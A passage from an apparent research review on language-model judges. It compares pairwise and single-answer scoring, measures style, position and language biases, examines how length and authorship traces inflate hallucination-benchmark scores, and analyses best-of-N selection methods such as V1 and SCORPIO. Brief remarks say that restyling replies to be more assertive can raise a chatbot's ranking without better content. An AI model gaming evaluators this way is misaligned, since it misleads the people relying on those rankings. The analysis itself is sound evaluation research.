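The system's results on other benchmarks are harder to trust. With Llama 3.1 as the judge, the system matched 99.7% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences between chatbot replies, while direct comparison matched 56.8%. People disagree about such replies too often for a judge to match nearly all the labels from content alone.

### Changing only the style

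The misleading pairs differ in content as well as style. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues isolated style by rewriting replies (*Pairwise or Pointwise?*, 2025). They call it "distracted evaluation" when an irrelevant feature changes a verdict even though the prompt states what to assess.

Their first experiment used 400 prompts, each with a question and three formatting rules, such as a fixed number of paragraphs. GPT-4 wrote a reply that obeyed all three rules, then a second version that was more assertive, wordier or more flattering but still obeyed them. Four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters judged only the formatting, so every pair should have been a tie. The models gave both replies the same score on 85% to 93% of pairs when they scored each reply separately, but declared a tie on only 2% to 7% when they compared the two directly, although the prompt offered a tie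 as an option.

The second experiment used MT-Bench replies. Tripathi and colleagues recorded which of two replies each judge preferred, then had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the other one in one of the three styles. They told o3-mini to preserve all factual claims, including false ones. When judges compared the two replies directly, about 35% of their preferences switched to the rewritten reply, compared with 9% when they scored each reply separately. The three styles had almost the same effect.

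A switched preference may not be an error, because the experiment didn't establish which reply was better. Rewriting can make a reply clearer, and the experiment had no neutral rewrite to measure this, so the 35% may overstate the effect of style. But both formats used the same rewrites, so the difference between them still needs explaining.

Random variation between runs is an unlikely explanation, because Tripathi and colleagues avoided it by reading the probabilities of the possible verdicts and combining both orders of the answers. Such variation can be large. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judged 29 pairs of good replies 50 times each, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the most common one.

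The size of the scale may matter more. When replies are scored separately, one that trails by a point must gain more than a point to overtake the other, but a small influence can reverse a joint verdict on two close replies. Yagubyan's judges also chose winners in joint comparison when the replies' average separate scores differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. He concludes that forced choices can exaggerate differences in quality. But both sets of replies averaged more than 9 out of 10, which left little room for the scores to differ.

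### Robust or merely insensitive?

A judge that gave every reply a 5 would tie on all equal pairs and never switch its preference, so a robust judge must also give worse replies lower scores. Tripathi and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B as judges, pairing a reply that obeyed all three formatting rules with one that broke one, two or all three.

Without restyling, the judges identified the better reply in both formats, especially when the other reply broke several rules. When GPT-4 made the worse reply more assertive, joint comparison became much less accurate, mainly when that reply broke only one or two rules. Separate scoring hardly changed. For these two judges and this criterion, separate scores therefore distinguished better replies from worse ones and were robust to the more assertive style.

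This result may not extend to factual errors. A judge can see a broken formatting rule without special knowledge, and one broken rule out of three is a large part of what it is judging. In tests by Doddapaneni and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo often did not lower its score for a long answer with a single factual error. Tripathi and colleagues recommend scoring answers separately when judging correctness too, but they tested only instruction following.

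In Landesberg's study, GPT-5 had the opposite problem when it scored replies separately. Most of its ties missed a difference, since the reference labels favoured one reply in about 87% of the pairs it scored equally. To tell whether a judge is robust or insensitive, a tester needs both pairs that deserve a tie and pairs that don't.

The choice of format also affects chatbot rankings. Tripathi and colleagues made the replies of three low-ranked models more assertive and had Llama 3.3 70B judge them again. The models rose sharply in a ranking based on joint comparisons and moved less in one based on separate scores. A developer could therefore improve a model's rank without improving the content of its replies.

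### Position bias with only one answer

A judge that sees only one answer cannot favour the first or second answer, as some small models almost always did in the dialogue tests by Luo and colleagues. It can still favour a score because of its position in the rubric, the list that describes what each score means. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) measured this bias in six open-weight models by showing them a five-point rubric in ten orders, so that every score appeared twice in each position. A judge without position bias would choose each position 20% of the time.

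On news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last option 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first option, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B chose each close to 20% of the time. The bias acts like a shifted threshold. If a rubric is listed from 1 to 5, a judge that favors the last option will be too lenient, and reversing the list will make it too strict.

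Xu and colleagues found that rubric order can affect which answer wins, even though much of the resulting bias should cancel out when both answers in a pair are scored with the same order. They ranked four answers to each prompt, first using scores from one fixed order and then using scores averaged over ten orders. The top-ranked answer changed on 15% to 41% of prompts.

Some of these changes probably come from ties. Repeated scoring in one fixed order gives nearly the same whole number each time, while averaging over different orders gives fractions that separate tied answers. Even GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge, changed its top answer on 21% to 38% of prompts.

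The order of criteria also matters when a judge scores several of them in one prompt. Moving a criterion within the list changed its average score by up to 0.80 points on a five-point scale. Averaging scores over a few random orders helps some judges and takes little computation. For those judges, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement in agreement with human ratings that ten orders gave.

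Testers might use a finer scale to reduce ties, but this can strengthen the bias. Moving from five to nine options nearly doubled the bias for Gemma 3 27B, from 0.114 to 0.220 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1.

### Preference for English answers

The language of an answer can also sway a judge that compares two answers. *Fairness or Fluency?* tested seven judges, including GPT-5.1, on 11,478 multiple-choice questions that translators had put into 14 languages. The judge saw one correct and one incorrect answer, one in English and the other in a different language. The prompt told it to ignore the language.

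The researchers measured the bias as accuracy when the correct answer was in English minus accuracy when it was in the other language. For English questions, most judges favoured the English answer whether or not it was correct. Judges differed on questions in other languages, with Aya Expanse 32B almost always favouring the English answer and M-Prometheus 14B almost always favouring the answer in the language of the question.

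One possible reason judges favor English answers is that they prefer predictable text, and English is usually the most predictable language for them. However, their preferences correlated only weakly with how surprising the text was, at about −0.3 to −0.4. Language still affected the verdict after the researchers accounted for predictability, most strongly for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba.

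These questions have definite right answers, so the test is closer to error detection than judgments of style are. But the judges did not score answers one at a time, and earlier studies found that judges also give lower scores to answers in less common languages in that format. The experiment therefore shows that judges are biased when they compare answers, but not whether comparison makes the bias larger.

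### Do stronger models show a smaller gap?

On the misleading pairs, the loss from comparison shrinks as the judges improve. It was 16 points for GPT-3.5, 13 for Llama 3.1 8B, 10 for GPT-4o-mini, 5 for GPT-4 and 2 for GPT-4o. The loss also falls in z-scores, which allow for the ceiling at 100%, from 0.42 for GPT-3.5 to 0.09 for GPT-4o, so it doesn't shrink only because strong judges have fewer errors left to make. The gain from comparison on RewardBench-Chat was also smaller for GPT-4o than for GPT-3.5, so the format affected the stronger judge less both when comparison helped and when it hurt.

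Larger models do not always show this improvement. In Tripathi and colleagues' test of rewritten replies, the share of joint preferences that switched was higher for the 70-billion-parameter Llama (37.8%) than for the 3-billion one (32.8%), but lower for the large Qwen model (32.3%) than for the small one (38.0%). Rubric bias was lower in the larger GPT-OSS model but higher in the larger Gemma model.

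Both Jeong et al. and Tripathi et al. tested judges from 2024 or earlier. GPT-5 did better when comparing answers in Landesberg's study, but those pairs were not designed to mislead. GPT-4o's results suggest that current models should lose little accuracy from comparison on LLMBar's misleading pairs, though answers written to exploit a newer judge's own preferences could still increase that loss.

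## Can a detector pick out the altered answer without checking the facts?

On some benchmarks, a detector can pick out the altered answer without checking the facts, because altering an answer leaves traces unrelated to its truth, such as a difference in length. While choosing test data for their own detector, Friel and Sanyal (2023), in *ChainPoll*, found that false answers in the question-answering part of Li and colleagues' benchmark, HaluEval, averaged 66 characters and right ones 14. About 90% of the right answers had fewer than 25 characters, compared with 5% of the false ones.

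A rule that rejects every answer of 25 characters or more would therefore have a balanced accuracy of about 92.5%. ChatGPT, which could read the questions as well as the answers, scored 62.59%. On matched pairs, rejecting the longer answer would identify the false one at least 85% of the time, since at most 10% of pairs contain a long correct answer and at most 5% contain a short false one.

The average excess of 52 characters is roughly nine words, so ChatGPT often ignored its instruction to add no more than about five.

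Other traces are harder to count. If a model wrote the false answers and people wrote the right ones, a detector can tell them apart by vocabulary and phrasing. An alteration can also clash with the text around it. One of Doddapaneni and colleagues' edits replaced Poland with London, and a sentence that treats London as a country looks wrong even to a reader who doesn't know which country belongs there.

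A trace inflates a detector's score only if the detector uses it. ChatGPT evidently made little use of length, perhaps because it had not been trained on the benchmark's labels and so had not learned to treat long answers as false. Judges often prefer longer answers, so the extra length may have contributed to its 49% score when it was given both answers. But a detector trained on the benchmark's labels can learn any trace that predicts them.

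### How a length rule scores in each format

Suppose a benchmark has four questions, and each altered answer is five words longer than the right one.

| Question | Right answer | Altered answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 words | 9 words |
| 2 | 10 words | 15 words |
| 3 | 16 words | 21 words |
| 4 | 22 words | 27 words |

Always rejecting the longer answer scores 100% in joint comparison. Using word count as the error score also scores 100% in separate scoring, and rejecting any answer longer than the reference scores 100% in reference-guided judgment.

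Judging one answer alone requires a fixed cut-off, and no cut-off gives a balanced accuracy above 62.5%. For example, rejecting answers of more than 12 words catches three of the four altered answers but passes only two of the four right ones. The rule does much better on pairs because it compares two answers to the same question, so the large differences in length between questions don't affect the result.

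The gap between single judgment and joint comparison is 37.5 points, even though the rule doesn't check any facts. The whole gap comes from P − S, the part due to measurement. With a language model, some of the gap could also come from J − P, the effect of seeing both answers, if the model compares the answers' lengths instead of their facts.

### PARALLAX and its text-only baseline

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tried to measure how far such traces inflate published scores. They ran 22 detection methods on six test sets, using the model Llama 3.3 70B. Most of the methods look for signs of error in a model's internal activity or in the probabilities it gives to words. Four of the test sets supply the answers in advance. For the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, Hussain and Kantarcioglu say that models wrote the answers freely and that the answers were labelled afterwards.

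Their baseline looks only at text. It turns each answer into a list of word weights, in which words that are rare across the collection count for more, and calculates how similar the lists for the false and the right answer are. The result is 1 if the answers use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report these AUROCs for the baseline:

| Test set with supplied answers | AUROC of the baseline |
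|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.98 |
| Legal questions | 0.89 |
| MedHallu (medical questions) | 0.71 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.69 |

They argue that a detector that scores no higher than this may only be picking up differences in wording.

The baseline needs both the right answer and the false one, so a monitor that sees only one chatbot reply could not calculate it. The formula also gives one number for each pair, while an AUROC requires a score for each answer, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu do not explain how they converted one to the other. The high AUROCs therefore don't establish that a detector could recognize a false answer by its wording when it sees that answer alone. For HaluEval, Friel and Sanyal's figures are better evidence that it could, because they concern length, which a detector can measure from a single answer.

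Hussain and Kantarcioglu also report that the baseline explains 81% of the variance in the methods' AUROCs on the four sets with supplied answers, and 8% on the other two. The 81% is hard to reconcile with their published table of results. The baseline has only one value per test set, so it can explain differences between sets but not between methods on the same set. Differences between the four sets account for only about 6% of the variance in the table, and on HaluEval alone the methods' AUROCs range from 0.43 to 1.00. The paper doesn't describe the regression, so the 81% may come from other data, but it is not a reliable measure of how much traces matter.

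A more direct test used DRIFT, a classifier that Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained on changes in activity between a model's layers. Its AUROC on HaluEval was 0.96 with the supplied answers and 0.62 when a model wrote its own answers. Traces in the supplied answers could cause such a drop, but a model's own errors may also be harder to detect for other reasons. The size of the drop is uncertain because other tables in the paper list scores of 0.91 and 0.64 for DRIFT on the supplied answers.

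Many methods didn't benefit from the traces. Fifteen of the 22 scored between 0.43 and 0.58 on HaluEval, where counting characters would have scored far higher.

### Induced and spontaneous errors

Designers can avoid some traces by collecting spontaneous errors instead of instructing models to make errors. Liang and colleagues argue that instructions push errors in directions the designer has chosen. They add that researchers need spontaneous errors to study how a model's internal activity differs when it hallucinates. They suggest that future work test their view by sorting the errors in several benchmarks by type and comparing the mix.

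Spontaneous errors can also contain cues unrelated to the facts. In Liang and colleagues' news benchmark, journalists wrote the true continuations and language models wrote the false ones, so a detector might succeed by recognizing machine-written news, without knowing what happened. The eleven models tested scored only 44% to 60% in joint comparison, so they probably made little use of such cues.

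Belikova and Rykov describe PsiloQA, a benchmark that withholds the text needed to answer a question to induce the model to make up an answer. The model produces the errors itself, but they overrepresent the mistakes that models make when they lack information.

Luo and colleagues tested the same detectors on both kinds of error in single judgments. About 24% of the spontaneous replies contained hallucinations, compared with two-thirds of the induced replies, so plain accuracy is misleading. GPT-4o judged 81% of the spontaneous set and 80% of the induced set correctly, although it was much better at telling right from wrong replies in the induced set. The table therefore gives balanced accuracy and macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for right and wrong replies.

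| Detector | Macro F1, induced | Macro F1, spontaneous | Balanced accuracy, induced | Balanced accuracy, spontaneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalluJudge | 98.05 | 58.60 | 98.60% | 58.26% |
| GPT-4-0125 | 80.51 | 72.18 | 84.12% | 69.81% |
| GPT-4o | 78.75 | 70.74 | 81.79% | 68.76% |
| GPT-4-1106 | 74.93 | 69.25 | 80.96% | 66.46% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.49 | 53.46 | 73.93% | 54.83% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.82 | 53.11 | 53.62% | 56.66% |
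| Llama 2 7B | 40.08 | 19.28 | 49.92% | 49.95% |

Eight of the eleven detectors had a higher macro F1 on induced errors than on spontaneous ones, but macro F1 still depends partly on the share of replies that contain errors. Llama 2 7B, for example, called nearly every reply a hallucination, which gives a macro F1 of about 40 on the induced set and 19 on the spontaneous set. Its balanced accuracy was 50% on both, so it was no better at detecting one kind of error than the other. Balanced accuracy is the safer measure, and on it the four OpenAI models scored 13 to 19 points higher for induced errors.

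HalluJudge, a version of Llama 2 7B that Luo and colleagues trained on their own benchmark, shows by far the largest difference. Authorship is a likelier explanation for this than the model's small size. GPT-4 wrote all the induced errors, while the right replies in that set came from an existing dialogue dataset. In the spontaneous set, the same five models wrote both the right and the wrong replies, so recognizing the author would help much less. Luo and colleagues suggest that HalluJudge struggled with spontaneous errors because it is small, but the same model scored 98% on induced ones.

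Two other facts complicate this explanation. GPT-4 labelled the spontaneous replies and no person checked the labels, so any wrong ones would lower every detector's score. HalluJudge also reached 82.64% on Li and colleagues' dialogue replies, where ChatGPT had written the errors, so it learned more than GPT-4's habits.

Detectors' scores on induced and spontaneous errors can differ much more when the detectors have to locate the errors. In *DetailVerifyBench* (2026), models had to mark the wrong words in long image captions. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an F1 of 0.64 on inserted errors and 0.10 on real ones, while GPT-5.4 had 0.45 and 0.07. *DetailVerifyBench* concludes that inserted errors can still rank models correctly. Luo and colleagues' results support this for the four OpenAI models, which rank in the same order on both sets. But HalluJudge, which was trained on the same kind of altered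 answer as the induced set, falls from first on induced errors to fourth on spontaneous ones, so the ranking is much less trustworthy when it includes such a detector.

### Errors from real conversations

Even spontaneous errors usually come from questions that researchers chose. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) instead took 800 replies from conversations people had with 25 models in 2023. Annotators found hallucinations in 251 of the replies (31.4%). Among replies about mathematics and numbers, the rate was 60%.

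The best of six open-weight detectors, Qwen 3 32B, caught 65% of the wrong replies, and 63% of the replies it flagged were wrong. Its F1 was 64%, compared with 48% for a detector that flags every reply. These figures imply a balanced accuracy of about 74%.

Part of the shortfall reflects disagreement about what counts as an error. When three annotators labelled the same 200 dialogues, the average F1 between pairs was 74%, ten points above the best detector's score. In 85 of the 251 cases, the reply conflicted with the user's request. One user asked how to make amphetamines, and the model described the drug instead. A detector that looks for false claims could miss this kind of error because the reply may contain none. Ren and colleagues didn't test the detectors on induced errors, so their results don't show how much harder real errors are to detect.

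Detectors trained on altered text can find real errors in at least one setting. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained a version of Qwen 3 32B on errors that a model had inserted into scientific peer reviews. On 1,161 real reviews, the detector found all 20 that contained hallucinations. It also flagged 22.1% of the others, or about 250 reviews, so only about one warning in 14 was correct. Twenty cases are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely, but a detector that had learned only the traces of insertion would not have found them all.

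### What a minimal pair tests

The pair "U.S. Highway 60" and "U.S. Highway 70" has none of the traces described above. Both answers have the same length and style, so a rule that rejects the longer one can only guess. Two texts that differ in one small, chosen respect are called a minimal pair. Qiu and colleagues point out that when errors are inserted, the designer also knows exactly where each one is. Inserting errors also makes it possible to generate new items for each test, which models are less likely to have seen in training.

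The drawback is that the test is narrow. A detector that gets the highway pair right can tell these two highways apart, but it may still miss an invented road or a false claim about the road's history.

A minimal pair can also suggest a problem that never appears in practice. Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, tested this with English-to-German translation systems. They took correct translations, replaced a random noun with "Ding" ("thing"), and checked which version each system gave a higher probability. Translation systems hardly ever make this mistake, so a good test should find almost no preference for "Ding".

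Small systems trained to imitate larger ones ranked the "Ding" version higher in 5.3% of pairs when the original translations were written by people, and in 1.3% when they were machine translations. For a grammatical mistake that the systems also rarely make, the figure fell from 8.8% to 0.4%. Vamvas and Sennrich explain that human translations are unlike anything these systems would write, so how the systems rank two versions of such a text predicts little about their own output.

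The starting text also affected scores for mistakes that translation systems do make. The small systems preferred the complete translation to one with a missing clause in 71.3% of pairs based on human translations and 86.3% of those based on machine translations. Some of this difference may come from easier items, because the researchers dropped machine translations they couldn't check automatically.

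These experiments measured the probability a system assigns to a text, not its ability to detect errors, so they apply to detectors only by analogy. They suggest that testers should insert errors into chatbot replies, not encyclopedia articles, to learn how a detector will handle chatbot replies. Vamvas and Sennrich still recommend human-written pairs for testing how a model handles unfamiliar text.

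### Controls for traces

Testers can check for traces in four ways, each of which has a blind spot.

| Control | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only baseline | Cues that a simple program can learn from the answers | Cues too subtle for that program |
| Matched length | A benefit from extra words | Differences in style or phrasing |
| Harmless edits | A tendency to reject any rewritten text | Cues that appear only in false answers |
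| Several generators | Dependence on one model's habits | Habits that come from shared instructions |

A text-only baseline should get no more information than the detector. For a single judgment, that means one answer without its reference, and for a joint comparison, two answers without labels. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark of real and invented citations, includes a simple classifier that uses only the title's length, the number of authors and the year. It beat always choosing the more common label by 4.6 points, just under the five-point margin that the designers had set as a sign of a usable shortcut. They warn that this doesn't prove their invented citations resemble real errors, since they had only about 5 to 20 real examples of each type.

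Limiting length does not ensure that the original and altered answers match in length. If every altered answer were two words longer than the original, the pairs would stay within the limits that Li and colleagues and Luo and colleagues set, but the length rule would still score 100% on them by picking the longer answer. A tester can bring that score down to 50% by keeping equal numbers of pairs in which the altered answer is longer and shorter. Single judgments need a further check, because the two kinds of answer can still differ in their spread of lengths.

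Harmless edits work best when the model that wrote the false answers also writes them, with similar instructions. Otherwise, a detector could identify the false answers by recognizing which model wrote them, as may have happened with HalluJudge.

As a last control, *HalluPeer* trained detectors on errors inserted by Qwen 3 32B and tested them on errors inserted by Mistral Small 3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. The F1 for detecting errors changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average, so the detectors did not depend on patterns specific to one model. But all three models used the same list of error types and the same procedure, so any trace the procedure left would also have been present in the test errors.

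## Does comparison help when the errors are a model's own?

Comparison often helps a model find a correct solution among its own attempts, but the published gains overstate the effect of seeing two solutions together. The largest gain, 10 points on a mathematics competition, also reflects extra judging and a tournament that chooses which solutions to compare. When researchers held the amount of judging fixed, comparison still helped models select correct solutions on mathematics and puzzles but made little difference on code.

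### Best-of-N selection

In best-of-N selection, the model that writes the N solutions often also picks the one to submit. The usual measure is Pass@1, the share of problems on which the submitted solution is correct. It cannot exceed Pass@N, the share on which at least one of the N is correct. *GenSelect* (2025) describes three ways to choose: scoring each solution separately, comparing them in pairs, or putting all N into one prompt. The last method runs into prompt length limits above about sixteen solutions.

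The model makes these errors itself, so no pair consists of a correct solution and an altered copy of it. The two solutions can follow different methods, and both can be wrong. Sixteen solutions form 120 pairs. If 4 of the solutions are correct, only 48 pairs contain one right and one wrong solution, while 66 contain two wrong ones.

Prompts have to allow for both answers being wrong. In *OpenDeepThink*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) tell the judge to prefer the program that needs fewer changes if both look incorrect. It also matters which solutions are compared, because a wrong solution can win every comparison if it is never paired with a correct one.

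### How V1 picks a solution

Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, argue that models judge their own solutions better in pairs. Their selection method has five steps:

1. The model writes N solutions, usually 8 or 16.
2. The same model reads two of them in one prompt and rates the correctness of each from 1 to 10. The higher rating wins, and equal ratings make a tie.
3. A program pairs the solutions at random, then adds comparisons until each solution has met at least two opponents. For these later pairings it prefers opponents with similar results so far.
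4. The program spends the remaining comparisons on a Swiss-system tournament, a format familiar from chess. In each round it ranks the solutions and pairs neighbours in the ranking.
5. The solution with the highest weighted win rate becomes the answer.

The weight of a comparison depends on the gap between the two ratings:

weight = max(|rating A − rating B| / 9, 0.1)

Suppose a solution wins one comparison by 9 to 2 and loses another by 5 to 6. The win has a weight of 0.78 and the loss 0.11, so the weighted win rate is 0.78/0.89, or 88%, compared with an unweighted rate of 50%. The weights reduce the influence of near-ties, where the judgment was least certain. The tournament then focuses on such close pairs, because comparing a strong solution with a weak one adds little information.

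Singh and colleagues allowed one, two or three comparisons per solution, or 16, 32 or 48 comparisons for 16 solutions. Step 3 alone needs about 16, so the smallest budget leaves almost none for the tournament.

### V1's gains and its budgets

The main tests covered four open-weight models, two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family and two Qwen 3 models with 4 billion parameters. They used programming problems from LiveCodeBench and CodeContests and mathematics problems from the AIME and HMMT competitions. For the baseline, the model rated each solution alone on the same 1-to-10 scale. The table shows how many points V1 added to Pass@1 with 16 solutions per problem.

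| Benchmark | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | +7.3 | +6.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | +8.6 | +4.3 |
| HMMT 2025 | +10.0 | +6.7 |

HMMT has only 30 problems, so a 10-point gain is three more correct answers. The CodeContests result for GPT-OSS-20B is more reliable, with 12 more correct answers out of 165.

V1 also helped on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each bug and judged them without running any code. Submitting the first patch fixed 26.3% of the bugs, choosing a patch by scoring each one separately fixed 28.3%, and choosing with V1 fixed 33.3%.

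These gains can't be attributed to comparison alone, because V1 also does more judging. With 16 solutions, separate scoring makes 16 calls to the model, while V1 can make 48, each covering two solutions. Singh and colleagues therefore also gave both methods the same total number of calls. With 64 calls, the model wrote 16 solutions and made 48 comparisons under V1, while under separate scoring it wrote 32 solutions and rated each once. Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 45% on the coding benchmarks with V1 and 33% with separate scoring.

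This match is fair as a test of two complete systems, but the separate scorer used its extra calls on new solutions instead of rating the same 16 again, so the test can't show what repeated ratings would have achieved. New solutions raise the chance that a correct one exists, but they also add wrong ones that may get a perfect score.

### Do isolated scores lack a common scale?

Singh and colleagues attribute V1's advantage to the lack of a common scale for isolated scores. They point out that standard models of choice, such as the Bradley–Terry model, estimate strengths from wins and losses, which determine those strengths only up to a change of scale. This limits what we can learn from comparisons, but it doesn't establish that a model's ratings of two solutions to the same problem are incomparable.

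Selection also doesn't require scores that are comparable across problems, since differences between problems cancel out. Landesberg tested this by rescaling five judges' scores to fit the reference labels without changing the order of the scores. Their correlation with the labels rose by about 23% on average, but the choice of replies hardly improved.

The examples from V1 support a narrower explanation, that many scores reach the top of the scale. On one programming problem, the model gave 12 of 16 solutions a perfect 10 when it rated them alone. The solution it selected was correct in principle but too slow for large inputs. When it compared solutions in pairs, the model preferred a faster algorithm. Ties may also explain much of the result on SWE-bench Lite. In the five published examples, separate scoring ranks the patches almost in the order the model wrote them, and in three of the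 five it selects the first patch. This would happen if most patches tied and a program took the first.

A judge can also miss an error until it sees a different answer. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an HMMT problem that asks for the smallest possible product of three positive numbers. The correct answer is 1/576, but many of GPT-OSS-20B's solutions assumed that all three numbers were greater than 1 and arrived at 576.

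The model gave one of these wrong solutions a 10 in 19 of 20 attempts when rating it alone, but a 1 or a 2 in 17 of 20 when rating it in random groups of four. In one such group, three solutions answered 576 and one answered 1/576. This disagreement led the model to check whether the numbers could be smaller than 1, and it found the faulty assumption. A better scale would not have corrected the original 10, because the model was fully confident in the solution.

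Comparison helps in this way only when the solutions disagree, so if all four had answered 576, it would have given no hint. A second solution can also mislead. In one SWE-bench example, V1 chose a patch that changed two files and introduced new faults, while separate scoring chose a short, correct one. Singh and colleagues suggest that the complex patch looked more thorough, a surface cue like those that misled judges in Jeong and colleagues' tests.

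### Repetition, comparison and the tournament

Buvanesh and colleagues separate a judge's systematic errors from its random ones. Suppose a judge ranks a particular wrong solution above a particular right one with probability p. They split p into two parts:

p = p² + p(1 − p)

The first part is the squared bias and the second is the variance. At p = 50% each part is 0.25, so the judge is inconsistent. At p = 90% the parts are 0.81 and 0.09, so the judge is consistently wrong. Averaging many ratings pushes p towards 0 if the right solution has the higher average score and towards 1 if the wrong one does. Averaging therefore makes the ranking more stable, but it cannot correct a pair in which the wrong solution scores higher on average.

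The SCORPIO paper tested GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics, puzzles and code, with 128 solutions per problem. It compared three methods at equal dollar cost: repeated separate scoring, V1, and its own method, SCORPIO. SCORPIO shuffles the solutions into random groups of four, rates each group in one prompt, and averages each solution's ratings over several shuffles. On HMMT and the puzzles, SCORPIO's best accuracy was 2 to 7 points higher than that of the better alternative. On LiveCodeBench v6, all three methods peaked at about the same accuracy. Much of V1's 12-point lead on code at 64 calls may therefore be due to how the separate scorer used its budget.

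SCORPIO's success is also evidence against a strong version of the scale explanation. It averages ratings from different groups, which would work poorly if a 7 in one prompt had no relation to a 7 in another.

Buvanesh and colleagues kept the random schedule and changed only the group size to isolate the effect of seeing solutions together. On both mathematics and code, rating solutions alone produced more systematic errors than rating them in groups. This comparison is the closest equivalent here to J − P, the effect of seeing both answers. On code, rating solutions in groups of eight produced more systematic errors than rating them in smaller groups, possibly because the model had too much to compare.

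V1's tournament pairing seems to add little over random pairing. Singh and colleagues found that V1 reached 76.3% on LiveCodeBench v6 and random pairing 72.5%, a difference of five problems out of 131. When Buvanesh and colleagues compared the two using the same amount of compute, random pairing reduced the variance faster. Close pairs are harder to judge, so verdicts on them vary more between runs. But V1's pairing sometimes led to fewer systematic errors, so neither schedule is clearly better.

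Zhou and colleagues' results for a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, show how scoring rules can exaggerate the benefit of comparison. The model judged 500 pairs of its own programs, with one correct and one wrong program in each pair. Zhou and colleagues report 86% accuracy for comparison and 59% for single judgments. But a pair counted toward the 59% only if the model gave the right verdict on both programs. In single judgments, the model accepted 96.4% of the correct programs and rejected 62.2% of the wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 79.3%.

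If a pair with two equal verdicts earns half a point, the single judgments also score 79.3% on pairs, and the gap shrinks from 27 points to 7. From a balanced accuracy of 79.3%, the normal-curve formula predicts about 88% on pairs, or 93% if it also accounts for the model's reluctance to reject programs. The observed 86.2% is below both predictions, so these data give no evidence that comparison made the model more sensitive to errors. The comparison prompt allowed ties, and counting them as failures would have lowered the 86.2% somewhat.

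Comparison did reduce the number of judging calls. Zhou and colleagues tested 64 hard problems with 20 programs each. When they collected 14 single verdicts on every program and chose the one with the most approvals, they used 280 calls per problem and picked a correct program for 26% of problems. With 40 comparisons per problem, a seventh as many calls, they picked a correct program for 23%, a difference of about two problems. A random pick was correct 11% of the time, and half the problems had no correct program among the 20.

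*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) combines the two formats. It uses a knockout tournament to narrow a large pool of proofs to a shortlist, then judges each remaining proof several times on its own. A knockout among 100 proofs takes 99 comparisons, while judging each one eight times would take 800 judgments. The combination selected correct proofs more often than the knockout alone.

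Changing the judge can matter more than changing the format. When Buvanesh and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B judge Qwen3.5-4B's solutions instead of letting Qwen judge its own, accuracy rose from 67.6% to 75.0% on HMMT and from 57.0% to 71.6% on LiveCodeBench. GPT-OSS-20B is a stronger model, which probably explains most of this. But a judge of similar quality can make different mistakes. Gemma-4-E4B had about as much bias as Qwen on the coding solutions, yet the two disagreed on 13.9% of the pairs.

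### Good scores and poor choices

In the main test in Landesberg's study, Llama models wrote four replies to each of 5,000 prompts. GPT-5 scored each reply from 0 to 100, and the system selected the one with the highest score.

Landesberg measures the judge's choices by recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that they achieve. If random replies have an average quality of 0.70 and the best replies 0.90, a judge whose choices average 0.75 has a recovery of 25%. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%, even though its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference labels.

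The correlation looks fairly high because some prompts lead to better replies than others, and GPT-5's scores reflected this. About three quarters of the variation in its scores was between prompts. Among replies to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. GPT-5 also gave its top score to more than one reply on 99% of prompts in a sample of 500, so the final choice was usually random among the tied replies.

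On the 7,000 pairs that GPT-5 also compared directly, with ties allowed, recovery rose from 21.1% with separate scores to 61.2% with comparison. The set included 500 pairs with a deliberately unhelpful reply, so both figures would be lower on close pairs alone.

Ties from the coarse scale account for part of this gain, but breaking them doesn't guarantee better choices. When Landesberg averaged five separate scores for each reply in the sample of 500 prompts, ties for first place fell from 99% of prompts to 29%, while accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

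Comparison lost its advantage in a stricter test with four replies per prompt. Landesberg had the judge compare all six possible pairs and also calculated the result with only four comparisons. The table shows recovery.

| Judge | Prompts | Four separate scores | Six comparisons | Four comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

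Six comparisons used more than twice as many tokens as four scores and led to worse choices. But the samples are small, and differences of a few points are probably noise, since both judges did better with four comparisons than with six even though extra comparisons should normally help. GPT-5's separate scores also recovered 79.8% on these 40 prompts but only 21.0% on the main 5,000, so the pilot is a poor guide to the larger benchmark. Still, a gain on pairs does not guarantee a gain when the judge has to choose among four replies.

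### Can pairs train a judge that will see one answer?

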